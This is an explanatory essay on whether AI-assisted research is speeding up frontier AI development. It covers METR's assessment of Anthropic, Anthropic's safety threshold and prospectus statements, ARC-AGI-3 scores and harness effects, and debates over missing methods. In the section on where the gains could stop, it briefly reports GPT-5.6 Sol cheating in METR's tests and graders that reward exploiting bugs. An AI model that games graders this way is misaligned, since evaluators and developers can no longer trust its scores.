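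Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, defended the decision in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He also said that many of METR's conclusions match his own, though he finds it hard to quantify exactly how much AI speeds up the research.

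The redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement far more than METR considers ideal. Even with the full evidence, researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports some disagreement within METR's team. One reason to trust the result is that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to thezvi. Greenblatt, who works outside METR, had expected an acceleration of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

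METR's finding about future progress is the hardest to assess. It saw no evidence that algorithms, compute or data would hold back further progress in the next 12 months. But its understanding of these limits changed several times as it got more information, and it is not confident in the conclusion. Because Anthropic redacted the analysis, outside readers cannot check whether METR overlooked a limit.

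Later assessments may be easier to follow. Under a separate arrangement announced on 15 October, six METR employees have roughly the same access to Anthropic's internal systems as the company's own risk assessors. They can publish without prior approval, and Anthropic may redact only limited categories of information, such as customer data and certain details of model design, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

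### A single jump or a lasting change

The philosopher Toby Ord accepts the scores but interprets the trend line differently. Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier Claude models, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, he finds that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before.

Suppose models used to gain 10 points a year and gained 19 in the past year. If 5 of the 19 came from a single increase in model size, the underlying rate was 14 points a year. The distinction matters mainly for predicting next year's gain, because the jump in size may not recur.

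METR's finding on training compute may not settle this, because a company's total compute can grow smoothly while the size of its largest model increases in steps. Anthropic might have had the chips for a larger model for some time before it learned how to train one well. In that case, Mythos would reflect several years of compute growth at once.

The scores of later models are more useful, because progress should have returned to its old rate after Mythos if Mythos was only a one-time jump. According to thezvi, someone could still argue from the public models alone that there was a jump at Mythos and no other change, but not after including the unreleased models. However, these models finished training within about four months of one another, so the rate of progress has to be estimated from a short period. Ord's correction may also go too far if the earlier trend included jumps, because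 he would be removing a jump from one period but not from the period he compares it with.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, responds differently, pointing out that the test scores were the main evidence Anthropic allowed METR to publish, not METR's main reason for its conclusion. METR reports that the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. That is a fair point about METR's reasoning, but nobody else can use the redacted evidence to decide between 1.4 and 2.

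Ord's figure is also within METR's range, so he disputes only the size of the acceleration. His figure fits the evidence from code better too. If half of past progress was due to compute and AI causes 80% of the extra speed, as assumed before, an acceleration of 1.4 requires an uplift of only about 2.2.

### Anthropic and its rivals

Anthropic's acceleration looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models than with its own earlier ones. This argument began with Mythos Preview in the spring. Naam converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's public index and found that Mythos was well above the line through earlier Claude models. Across all companies, though, Claude had only moved from substantially behind OpenAI's models to narrowly ahead. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus used Naam's chart in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* to argue that Mythos was not far off the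 general trend.

Greenblatt questioned whether Naam's comparison was meaningful. Thezvi thinks it is, but that Claude should still be compared with its own past results. If the index has always underrated Claude, it probably underrates Mythos too, so a sudden improvement in Claude's position would be real. METR suggests that the gap may be smaller because Anthropic was catching up, or because its rivals tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks, which would make their scores overstate their abilities.

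If Anthropic improved quickly because it was catching up with competitors, that would seriously weaken the claim that AI sped up its progress. A company that is behind can improve quickly without automation by learning from published methods and hiring people who know how the leader works. But catching up explains less of Anthropic's progress the further ahead it gets. The economist Karthik Tadepalli examined the public data expecting to cast doubt on METR's result but, Rodriguez reports, ended up convinced by it.

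How soon adaptable general agents arrive depends more on the pace of the best models from any company than on the pace of one company. If Anthropic doubled its speed but the best models overall kept improving at the old rate, Anthropic would change which company leads but wouldn't bring later systems much closer. Epoch AI's three measures make it plausible that the whole industry has sped up, but public trends aren't enough to separate the effect of AI assistance from that of larger budgets.

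Public trends also lag behind laboratories' internal progress. OpenAI and Google have internal models too, so a chart that includes Anthropic's but not theirs makes Anthropic look further ahead than it is. To settle the matter, several laboratories would have to give an evaluator the scores of all their models and the date each one finished training.

### Work that is hard to grade

The AECI covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so a doubling on the index could overstate the gain in other kinds of work. METR acknowledges this and is less sure how far the acceleration extends to broad or loosely defined tasks.

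Naam argues that the bias is built into benchmarks, because a test that a program can grade has to leave out many of the complications of real work. His best evidence is the slow growth of OpenAI's internal time horizon, but it comes from a different company and covers a short period. He notes that Anthropic has not released data detailed enough for a similar comparison.

The index can also miss real progress. METR points out that improvement in AI's mathematics scores has not sped up much, although AI systems have recently begun to solve famous problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. One possible reason is that benchmarks have a maximum score. A model that already answers 95% of the questions correctly has little room to improve on that test, however much better it becomes at problems outside it.

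These errors may not cancel out. A mathematician or a program can check a proof, even when it solves a famous problem, so the evidence for acceleration remains strongest where feedback is good. As with time horizons, a model can also gain many points on the AECI just by becoming more reliable at familiar tasks.

### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles how fast capabilities improve. The company plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely by then. Its public statements about this kind of risk changed a great deal during 2026.

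In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the argument relied substantially on evidence that was not public, including internal tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey. In May, METR agreed with the conclusion but found the argument for it inadequate. The survey was too small and its questions too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could accelerate research substantially before automating all of it. Six months later, METR concluded that AI was probably already accelerating research in this way.

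Anthropic's August risk report put the speed-up at "less than a factor of 2" and stated that the company's models had not reached the threshold. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers. That is consistent with the report's wording, but few readers would have guessed that the figure was so close to 2. METR also compared the public report with a private version and concluded that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration.

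The published estimates then rose. Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the system card (technical report) released with Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and about 1.7 times in the card for Haiku 5.5. METR's estimate of 1.9 times is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released.

By late October, Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. In the first amendment to its prospectus, it warned that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. It also admitted that it had not always recognised a significant acceleration immediately and might fail to again, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*. By the second amendment, filed on 10 November, Anthropic had determined that it had met the threshold, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). It based this on its overall rate of progress and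 its expectations of future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had judged that the model did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. The November determination is therefore partly a forecast, so it adds less to METR's measurement than a second measurement would.

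Anthropic may already have crossed the threshold, depending on how much of a doubling in the pace of progress AI must cause. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks it has, based on her colleagues' findings and Anthropic's policy. Her view is reasonable if AI only has to be the main cause. If AI has to produce the whole doubling by itself, METR's central estimates fall short, because they imply that AI makes progress about 1.67 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

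Anthropic has mixed incentives when reporting whether its progress has sped up. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the original prospectus, thezvi describes "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, as the company's core business plan, so investors may welcome signs that it works. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, offers investors 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, or about $58–64 billion in total. But meeting the threshold brings safety obligations and public scrutiny, and a company can face legal claims over misleading statements in a prospectus.

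On the day METR published its assessment, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would release its own analysis within weeks, covering how fast it is progressing and where it stands against its safety policy. The analysis would be most useful if it included an estimate of how fast Anthropic would be improving its models now without AI, with enough of the reasoning for others to check. A laboratory could get some direct evidence by giving similar research projects to teams with and without its latest agents, then comparing how much each team's discoveries improve a model trained with the same compute.

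## Whether current methods are already producing fluid ability

METR's doubling applies to well-specified tasks, and a model can improve at those by practising steps it already knows. But if refining current methods also improves fluid intelligence, anything that speeds up that work would bring adaptable agents sooner. In 2026, models improved enormously on a test of learning in unfamiliar games. Some researchers think current methods can never lead to general intelligence, and how strongly this result counts against their view depends on how the models improved and how far the ability extends.

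### From training environments to general strategies

The proposed route goes through reinforcement learning. A model practises in a *training environment*, which consists of a starting situation, a set of permitted actions, rules for what each action changes, and a grader that scores the result. A broken program with tests that pass once it works again is one example, and a small puzzle game is another. The route has four steps:

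1. Agents build a large number of environments with different rules, goals and tools.
2. A model practises in all of them, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores.
3. Since no single trick works everywhere, the model picks up general strategies, such as exploring before committing to a plan, changing one thing at a time and dropping a hypothesis that has failed.
4. The model applies these strategies to a task unlike any it has practised.

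The argument for the third step is that variety makes memorising a poor strategy. A model that practises on ten mazes can memorise the routes, but one that practises on a million does better to learn how to map a maze. Similarly, a model that practises in enough different kinds of environment might do best to learn how to investigate, which would give it the habits of a fluid thinker as a crystallized skill.

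Automation would help most directly with the first step, because building environments is largely software engineering. But OpenAI's success rates showed that the agents are not yet strong at building them.

### The knowledge production loop

The second step depends on a *knowledge production loop*, in which a system's own attempts create the data it later learns from. AlphaGo, the Go program that combined a quick network with a slower search, is the best-known example. The loop works like this:

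1. The network learns from a database of expert human games to propose likely moves, and a second network learns to estimate who is winning.
2. The search uses both networks to look ahead, and usually finds better moves than the first network would have chosen alone.
3. The program plays games against itself and records the moves and the winner.
4. Both networks train on these games, which gives the next search a better starting point.

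Suppose the network gives a strong but unusual move a 10% chance of being best. The search looks ahead, finds that the move usually wins, and raises its chance to 60%. After training on that result, the network proposes the move at once, which leaves more time to search the positions that follow. The network has stored what the slow search found, and this makes later searches more productive. AlphaZero, a successor, learned from the rules alone, without the human games, and surpassed the best earlier programs at Go, chess and shogi.

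Reinforcement learning gives language models a similar loop, since they learn from their own graded attempts. But Go always has a clear winner and a program can simulate it perfectly, while many real tasks have neither advantage.

The loop also learns slowly from tasks that are far beyond the model. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model tries each task several times, and training uses the differences between its better and worse attempts. If an attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that eight independent attempts include both a success and a failure is

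1 − *p*^8 − (1 − *p*)^8.

This is over 99% when *p* is one half, but less than 8% when *p* is 1 in 100. A model therefore learns most from tasks it can already do about half the time. To learn an unfamiliar skill, it needs a series of intermediate tasks, each slightly harder than the last. Agents could speed this up considerably if they learned to build such a series themselves.

AlphaZero also shows that a loop can achieve a lot without producing adaptability. The same training procedure worked for three games, but it had to train a new network for each one, and nothing learned in Go helped with chess. In Chollet's terms, the loop produced superb skill programs but didn't change the intelligent system that made them. Language models have a better chance of transferring what they learn between domains, because one network practises in all of them. But the loop will increase fluid intelligence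 only if the model gets better at learning, rather than just learning more answers.

### Where the gains could stop

Agents might build many environments with little real variety. For example, thirty game mechanics, such as pushing blocks or avoiding guards, can be combined three at a time to make 4,060 games. A model that masters them all will have practised combining rules, which is useful, but will have seen only thirty mechanics. If the agents that write the games learned from the same text as the model that plays them, they may also overlook the same possibilities as the model.

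Faulty graders are another danger. If a grader rewards an answer that exploits a bug, training strengthens the habit of looking for bugs. Developers don't want this habit, but it may transfer very well to new tasks, as GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in METR's tests suggests.

Even with varied environments and good graders, the model may learn to recognise the type of problem and apply the matching recipe. It would then do well on new problems of a known type but badly on a new type. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes an extreme case from a test with Duke University. Using a hand-built set of instructions and tools, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the builders knew and 0% on one they didn't. The result shows that a near-perfect score in one environment can fail to predict performance in another. But because people wrote the strategies, it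 doesn't show that strategies learned through reinforcement learning would fail in the same way.

Whether automating routine AI research leads to adaptable general agents or stalls short of them could depend on how far training transfers between tasks. Suppose training on one family of tasks raises a model's score on new tasks from that family from 20% to 80%, and its score on an unrelated family from 20% to 26%. The second gain is a tenth of the first. At that rate, a laboratory would have to build training environments for nearly every field it cared about, and automation would advance field by field, as ARC Prize expected in 2025. If the second score rose to 56% instead, training in a few fields would do much to prepare the model for the rest.

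*Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025) predicts that reinforcement learning will start producing gains on tasks that nobody trained for directly. It expects these gains to be smaller than those from pre-training between 2019 and 2023, when models trained on broad internet text improved at almost everything. It argues that they will be smaller because the remaining abilities are more specialised and less related to one another. This is a guess rather than a measurement, and it may underestimate what unrelated tasks have in common, since a person who explores carefully in one field often does so in another.

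### Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3 is the third test in the series that began with Chollet's puzzles, and it comes closer than the first two to measuring what the launchpad claim depends on. Each environment is a small turn-based game with several levels. The player gets no instructions and has to find out what the actions do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The games use only basic ideas that people understand without training, and people with no preparation solved all 135 of them.

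The score rewards learning from little experience. For each level, it compares the number of actions the AI took with a human reference number:

(human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1.

On ARC-AGI-3, an AI that needs 100 actions where the reference player needed 10 scores 1% on that level. Later levels count for more. At launch, the reference was the second-best of ten first-time players, a demanding standard. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

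When the test came out in March 2026, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37%. In April, a revision of the test's technical paper put the best launch score at 0.50%, for Opus 4.6. GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8%, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 30.16% for that model on 24 July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the same standard conditions.

Squaring makes the rise look steeper than the change in ability. If a model once needed four times as many actions as the reference player to finish a level and now needs twice as many, its score on that level rises from 6% to 25%. A score of 62.7% could come from finishing every level with about 26% more actions than the reference, or from matching it on about five-eighths of the weighted levels and failing the others. But the formula can't account for a change from failing almost every level to solving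 most of them.

The records of play also look like learning. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra invented a shorthand for each game to note where the objects were, how they interacted and which actions it planned next. In a separate setup that let it run code, it wrote new tools as it found new rules. For a maze game with guards, it started with a program for finding routes, added one for combat and another for moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened on the screen. The human testers didn't have these tools, so this setup is a poor basis for comparing Astra with people.

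Once a model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing far more actions than people even after it could solve the games. With a different harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

The count covers actions but not thinking, so a model can consider hundreds of possible moves between one action and the next without adding to it. This fits Chollet's definition, which is about experience, but a model that learns efficiently from experience can still be expensive to run. Astra's best run cost $18,817. It covered at most the 110 games, out of 135, that are not public, so it cost at least $171 per game, while a human tester earned about $18 for each game completed. Computing prices will probably fall, and for a problem where each trial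 takes a thousand chips for a week, a model that thinks longer and runs fewer trials would be well worth the money.

### Why another harness gave 99.9%

A harness is the software that shows the game to the model and carries out the model's actions. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses the memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models.

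OpenAI had discovered in July how much these features matter. It was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had finished the video game *Pokémon FireRed*, did so badly on simple puzzle games. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its recent moves and some brief notes but had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, which summarises older material instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol produced about a sixth as much text.

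Astra's results show the same effect. OpenAI's models have a setting for how much they reason before they act, and ARC Prize tested all six levels with both harnesses.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

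The amount of reasoning per move hardly matters when Astra can keep its earlier work, but more reasoning mostly helps when it can't, presumably because it has to reconstruct more each time. Oddly, Astra did twice as well with no private reasoning as with a little, possibly because a model with no private reasoning puts more of its thinking into its visible notes, which the Standard harness keeps.

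Astra's 99.9% is the highest of six similar scores, which average 98.3%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many outlets, including TNW, compared it with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%.

Whether the higher score is legitimate depends on how it is used. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes the Provider Adapter as proprietary software that rival developers cannot use. That is a good reason not to rank companies by the score, but a weaker reason to doubt that Astra learned the games, since people taking the test also remember their reasoning between moves. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that when OpenAI published Sol's higher score, Chollet rejected harnesses that are built for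 the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings that every customer can use, as long as testers report them along with the cost. By that rule, 99.9% fairly describes what Astra can do in normal use.

ARC Prize still thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. It considers Astra "meaningful progress towards generalization" but does not claim that Astra is generally intelligent. The games are small, with fixed rules and definite goals, whereas a researcher may have to decide what the goal is and cope with results that differ between runs. An agent investigating an unfamiliar fault in a training run would face both difficulties.

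### When a new test becomes a training target

A laboratory can prepare a model for a test without seeing the questions. ARC Prize keeps most of its games secret, but the format has been public since March, and anyone can play 25 of them. Developers could have agents write thousands of similar games, and they can also study how earlier models failed. By the time ARC Prize published *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, it had recorded over a million games, and its records of AI play include the models' reasoning.

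Gemini 3 Deep Think showed signs of such familiarity with the older puzzles. When given a grid of numbers, it reasoned about green and magenta squares. People see those colours when they solve the puzzles on a screen, but the model's input did not include them.

Claude Opus 5 gives the clearest reason to doubt the newer test, ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize attributed the model's jump to 30% to stronger logical reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed the model after the test's format became public and has not explained the gain. Targeted training on similar puzzles is one plausible cause. The article also reports that Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. That was about level with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5, and the improvement over Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3.

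In a Witness puzzle built from common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, so it must have recognised or guessed them. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on data from the same genre, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used. One person's benchmark is a small sample, and a single low score could be chance, but the pattern is what one would expect if a good part of the gain had stayed close to the practised domain.

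The gain still has some value. The proposed route to fluid intelligence involves training on thousands of varied games, so developers who train for the test may be doing the same thing as developers who try to teach general strategies. If a model that practises on puzzle games also gets better at debugging an unfamiliar kind of chip, the training has taught it something about investigation. The test loses much of its value as a measure of adaptability if the model gets better only at puzzle games.

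A model's first score on a new kind of test is therefore more informative than its score six months later. By that standard, the record before Astra is discouraging. Models did well on the first ARC tests after developers had time to work on them, then scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when it appeared. Part of that failure was due to a harness that discarded their reasoning, so they were probably more capable than their scores suggested. In a more encouraging example from OpenAI, Sol beat a randomised daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game released after its training cutoff. But the game is a sequel, and players had written a great deal about the original.

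Astra's result is harder to explain by preparation alone, because it solved nearly all the secret games and usually needed fewer actions than a person. The next test format will provide better evidence. If models as capable as Astra do well on it in the first week, with their normal memory features switched on, that will be strong evidence that current methods produce fluid intelligence. If they start near zero again and catch up within months, developers are probably fixing one weakness after another.

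A laboratory could already test whether current methods produce fluid ability. It could train two copies of a model with the same compute, one on puzzle games and one on more of its usual tasks, and compare them on work unrelated to games. It could then repeat the experiment with ten, a hundred and a thousand families of environments. If performance on the unrelated work rose steadily with the number of families, the third step of the route would be working. If it levelled off early, more environments would mainly add crystallized skill.

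### Learning that outlasts the task

Astra learns a game while playing it, by keeping notes and reasoning in its context, the text available to a model as it works. Its network does not change, so it starts the next game in the same state as it started the first, unless somebody gives it the old notes. A fluid general agent would need to carry over what it learns, as an engineer does who spends a month with an unfamiliar chip and becomes faster at everything involving that chip, and somewhat faster with the next unfamiliar one.

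Overall scores can hide this weakness. In their 2025 assessment of GPT-4 and GPT-5, Hendrycks and colleagues weighted ten abilities equally, including long-term memory storage. A model that was perfect at the other nine would score 90% even if it could store nothing.

Saved notes are the simplest remedy. Agno, a vendor of agent software, has published its own results on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, including "warm" runs, in which an agent starts with notes from earlier runs. The runs that scored 100% were all warm. But GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.15% in a "cold" run, without notes, and 94.81% in one of the warm runs, so the notes did not help reliably. Agno also gave notes from GPT-5.6 to other companies' models. With these notes, Grok 4.6 completed 168 of the 183 levels and DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 106 before the run stopped.

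These results provide little evidence about learning to learn. An agent that returns to the same game with notes on how the game works is remembering a solution, which is crystallized skill. It would be more impressive if notes from twenty games helped an agent play a twenty-first with different rules. The company also reported its own scores, on games that everyone can study, and it has a product to sell.

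A better experiment would follow agents through weeks of related but varied work, such as maintaining a large, unfamiliar program. One group would keep its notes from day to day, while the testers would erase the other group's notes every evening. If the first group pulled further ahead each week, it would be learning on the job. The testers could then move both groups to a second unfamiliar program. If the first group did better there too, that would show it had also become better at learning, since notes about the old program alone could not explain the advantage.

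### Whether automated research had anything to do with it

Even if all of Astra's gain on ARC-AGI-3 reflects fluid intelligence, automated research may not have produced that gain. In its accounts of the Opus 5 and Astra results, ARC Prize describes how the models play and does not credit automated research with the improvement. Anthropic has not explained Opus 5's gain. OpenAI's pre-training researchers credited people with every central idea behind Astra. Agents surely wrote much of the code for both models, but they do so for almost everything these companies now make.

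The best-documented link between automated research and adaptability is small. To find out why GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 failed, ARC Prize wrote out the right strategy for each public game, then had the coding agents Codex and Claude Code compare it with the models' recorded reasoning. OpenAI says ARC Prize's analysis of GPT-5.5 inspired it to examine Sol's attempts in the same way, which led it to the two settings that tripled the score. So AI agents did some of the routine analysis that preceded a large rise in Sol's score on a test of adaptability. But people noticed the cause of Sol's low score, and the fix let Sol use an ability it already had.

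To show a stronger connection between automation and adaptability, a laboratory would have to record whether agents or people built each training environment. It could then train a second model without the agents' environments and compare it with the original on unfamiliar tasks. If the original adapted better, and people could not have built as many environments in the same time, automation would have produced that gain sooner.

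## Whether automation would help find new methods

Practice in varied environments may never produce full fluid ability, however many environments agents build. If so, a fluid general agent would need a method nobody has found yet, and automating routine research would bring such an agent sooner only by helping someone find that method.

### What the doubters think is missing

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, has long argued that making language models bigger will not lead to human-level intelligence. The Transformer newsletter article *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* sets out his case and several rival ones. It starts with how little experience people need to learn a skill. Its author learned to drive in about 50 supervised hours, while Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles, plus billions in simulation,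 and still sometimes drives in circles.

LeCun thinks machines lack a good *world model*, which predicts what each possible action would lead to. An agent with an accurate world model can reject a bad plan without carrying it out, so it needs fewer real attempts. His proposed design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), compresses a scene into a more abstract description and predicts the next description. It can ignore details such as the position of each leaf on a windy day, whereas a video generator has to produce every pixel of the next frame. LeCun wants to pair JEPA with a second system that acts, learns from the consequences and applies the lessons elsewhere. A robot running Meta's V-JEPA 2 has moved unfamiliar objects on command, but that is still far from learning a new job.

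Language models may also form world models without a new design. In 2022, researchers trained a small model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, and it developed an internal representation of the board, which it had never been shown. But in a later study, models that predicted New York driving directions almost perfectly had an internal map full of impossible streets. Good predictions evidently don't guarantee a coherent world model, and an agent with an incoherent one would struggle in unfamiliar situations.

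Other researchers point to different gaps. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, wants systems to learn from their own experience instead of human text. Yuan Cao, formerly of Google DeepMind, thinks a network with fixed weights can only recombine what it has stored, and wants to add symbolic reasoning over concepts that the system can revise. Andrej Karpathy told Patel in October 2025 that models have no equivalent of sleep, during which he thinks the brain distils the day's experience into lasting changes. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thinks there is about a 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing. Because researchers agree so little on what to look for, they can't give the search to agents as a well-specified task.

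Ruthenis (2025) gave the most sweeping version of this view in *A Bear Case*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Ruthenis argued that language models can solve only problems whose solutions are in their training data, and problems very similar to those. He argued that reinforcement learning would add reliable tools for some fixed tasks but would not generalize much beyond fields where answers are easy to verify. Ruthenis expected someone to find a different approach, probably in the 2030s, and thought it might be only a slight change to current designs.

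Some of these predictions have held up poorly. *A Bear Case* predicted that GPT-5 and its successors would bring only subtle improvements and that models would fail whenever they left the environments they had practised in. GPT-6 Astra's play in the secret ARC-AGI-3 games is hard to reconcile with that prediction. Ruthenis also wrote that if AI solved mathematics, the rest of the predictions might no longer hold. AI has not solved mathematics, but it has begun to solve famous open problems. The prediction about verification has held up better, since the clearest gains in 2026 were still on work that a program can grade. A milder bear case therefore remains plausible, in which current methods produce some fluid ability but not the kind that lasts beyond the task or copes with vague goals.

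### Many small improvements or a few large ones

Automation is already good at finding small improvements, so it would help most in finding any new method that is necessary if large advances were made of many small ones. The best evidence on what past advances consisted of concerns *algorithmic progress*, meaning improvements in methods that give the same capability for less compute. An earlier study estimated that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out where that gain came from.

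They began with a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and replaced one component at a time with an older version. Most of the newer components saved less than half the compute. A modern transformer with all of them was only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older type of network that reads text one word at a time. Multiplying the separate gains predicts 21.7 times, so the small improvements partly overlapped.

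Gundlach and colleagues then measured how the gains changed with scale. If the old method uses compute *C*, the new method needs only *C*/*f*(*C*) to match it. The function *f* is roughly constant for most improvements, but it grows with *C* for the switch from LSTMs to transformers. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient for an easy target and 29 times as efficient for a harder one. The table shows their extrapolation to the compute used for notable models in 2023. Its shares are calculated from logarithms because the gains multiply.

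| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of text | 3.7 times | 16% |
| All the smaller changes together | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 times | 100% |

On this account, one architectural change mattered far more than everything else, and mattered most to those who could afford large training runs. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that much of the measured gain may come from scaling up a handful of such changes.

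The study extrapolates a long way from its experiments, in which no model had more than 29 million parameters. The two large changes still account for most of the explained gain if the measured difference in scaling is off by 25% in either direction. But the total is 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate, so there may be many small improvements that nobody has counted. The study also leaves out reinforcement learning and includes no experiments on training data.

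Data may be a big omission. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models with every combination of yearly model designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs only 3.7 times. This result and the earlier one can both be right, because Patel and Han started with GPT-2, which was already a transformer. They tested on fairly easy multiple-choice questions, though, and they think careful filtering may matter less for large models. Ryan Greenblatt pointed out to them that automated researchers could find many improvements to data just by training on different data and comparing the results.

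*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) cites a 2013 review which found that progress in fields such as chess and Go programs was mostly incremental and fairly smooth from year to year.

The history of language models suggests that automation could speed up a lot of useful work without producing the kinds of changes that mattered most. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) adds that many engineering gains have a ceiling. For example, a program can't use more than 100% of a chip's capacity, so agents that write better code for a given chip will eventually run out of improvements.

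A method that made models more adaptable might also hardly show up in a history of training efficiency. The post lists reasoning models among the advances that an efficiency figure doesn't really capture, yet they were the first language models that ARC Prize credited with any fluid intelligence.

### How two large advances came about

The idea behind the transformer was partly old. Earlier translation programs processed a sentence one word at a time and used a mechanism called attention to refer back to the words that mattered. In 2017 a team at Google dropped the word-by-word processing and relied on attention alone. They supported the idea with a small experiment, in which their largest translation model trained for three and a half days on eight chips. It took years of larger and larger training runs, mostly at OpenAI, to show how useful the design was.

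Agents could have sped up the first experiment. They might even have thought of it, since removing part of a working system to see whether it is needed is a routine test. But deleting only the word-by-word reading would have failed, because attention alone does not capture word order. The team also had to add information about each word's position and redesign much of the rest of the system. An agent that gave up after the first bad result, as the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study did, would have rejected the idea.

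The main idea behind reasoning models, reinforcement learning, was already decades old. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that it began to work on language models partly because the models had become good enough to sometimes succeed. A model learns very little from problems it almost never solves.

If Millidge is right, better pre-training and better data made an old idea workable, so faster work on the existing approach would have brought reasoning models sooner even if nobody had spent more time on new approaches. Similarly, a way of learning on the job that fails with today's models might work with next year's. Finding out would require retrying it on each new model, which agents are well suited to do.

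Finding a better balance between model size and training text required even less invention. Until 2022, many developers followed a rule that made models too large for the amount of text they trained on. Researchers later traced the error to test models that were too small, a failure to count some parameters, and a fixed warm-up period at the start of training. An agent that rechecked the original analysis might have caught at least the uncounted parameters. But according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, finding the error took a series of massive training runs, and the error made little difference until models became very large.

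Compute would also limit the value of a discovery. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capabilities only if a developer has enough training compute to use them. In that case, automated research could find an excellent method years before anyone could benefit from it.

### How automation could help the search

Unusual designs take a lot of work to try because few tools exist for them. *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* gives a precedent for automation making new designs easier to try. Researchers once worked out by hand the equations for adjusting each new type of network during training. Software such as Theano automated this step, though not the invention of new networks, and let researchers test a design without weeks of error-prone algebra. This helped to start the deep learning boom.

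Suppose a researcher wants to test new learning rules, each of which takes 12 weeks to build and 2 weeks to test. If 1 in 50 works, she will need about 13 years on average to find one. If agents cut the building time to 2 weeks, the average wait falls to less than 4 years. The wait falls this much because building is the slow part. If each test also took 12 weeks, the same cut in building time would shorten the wait by only about 40%.

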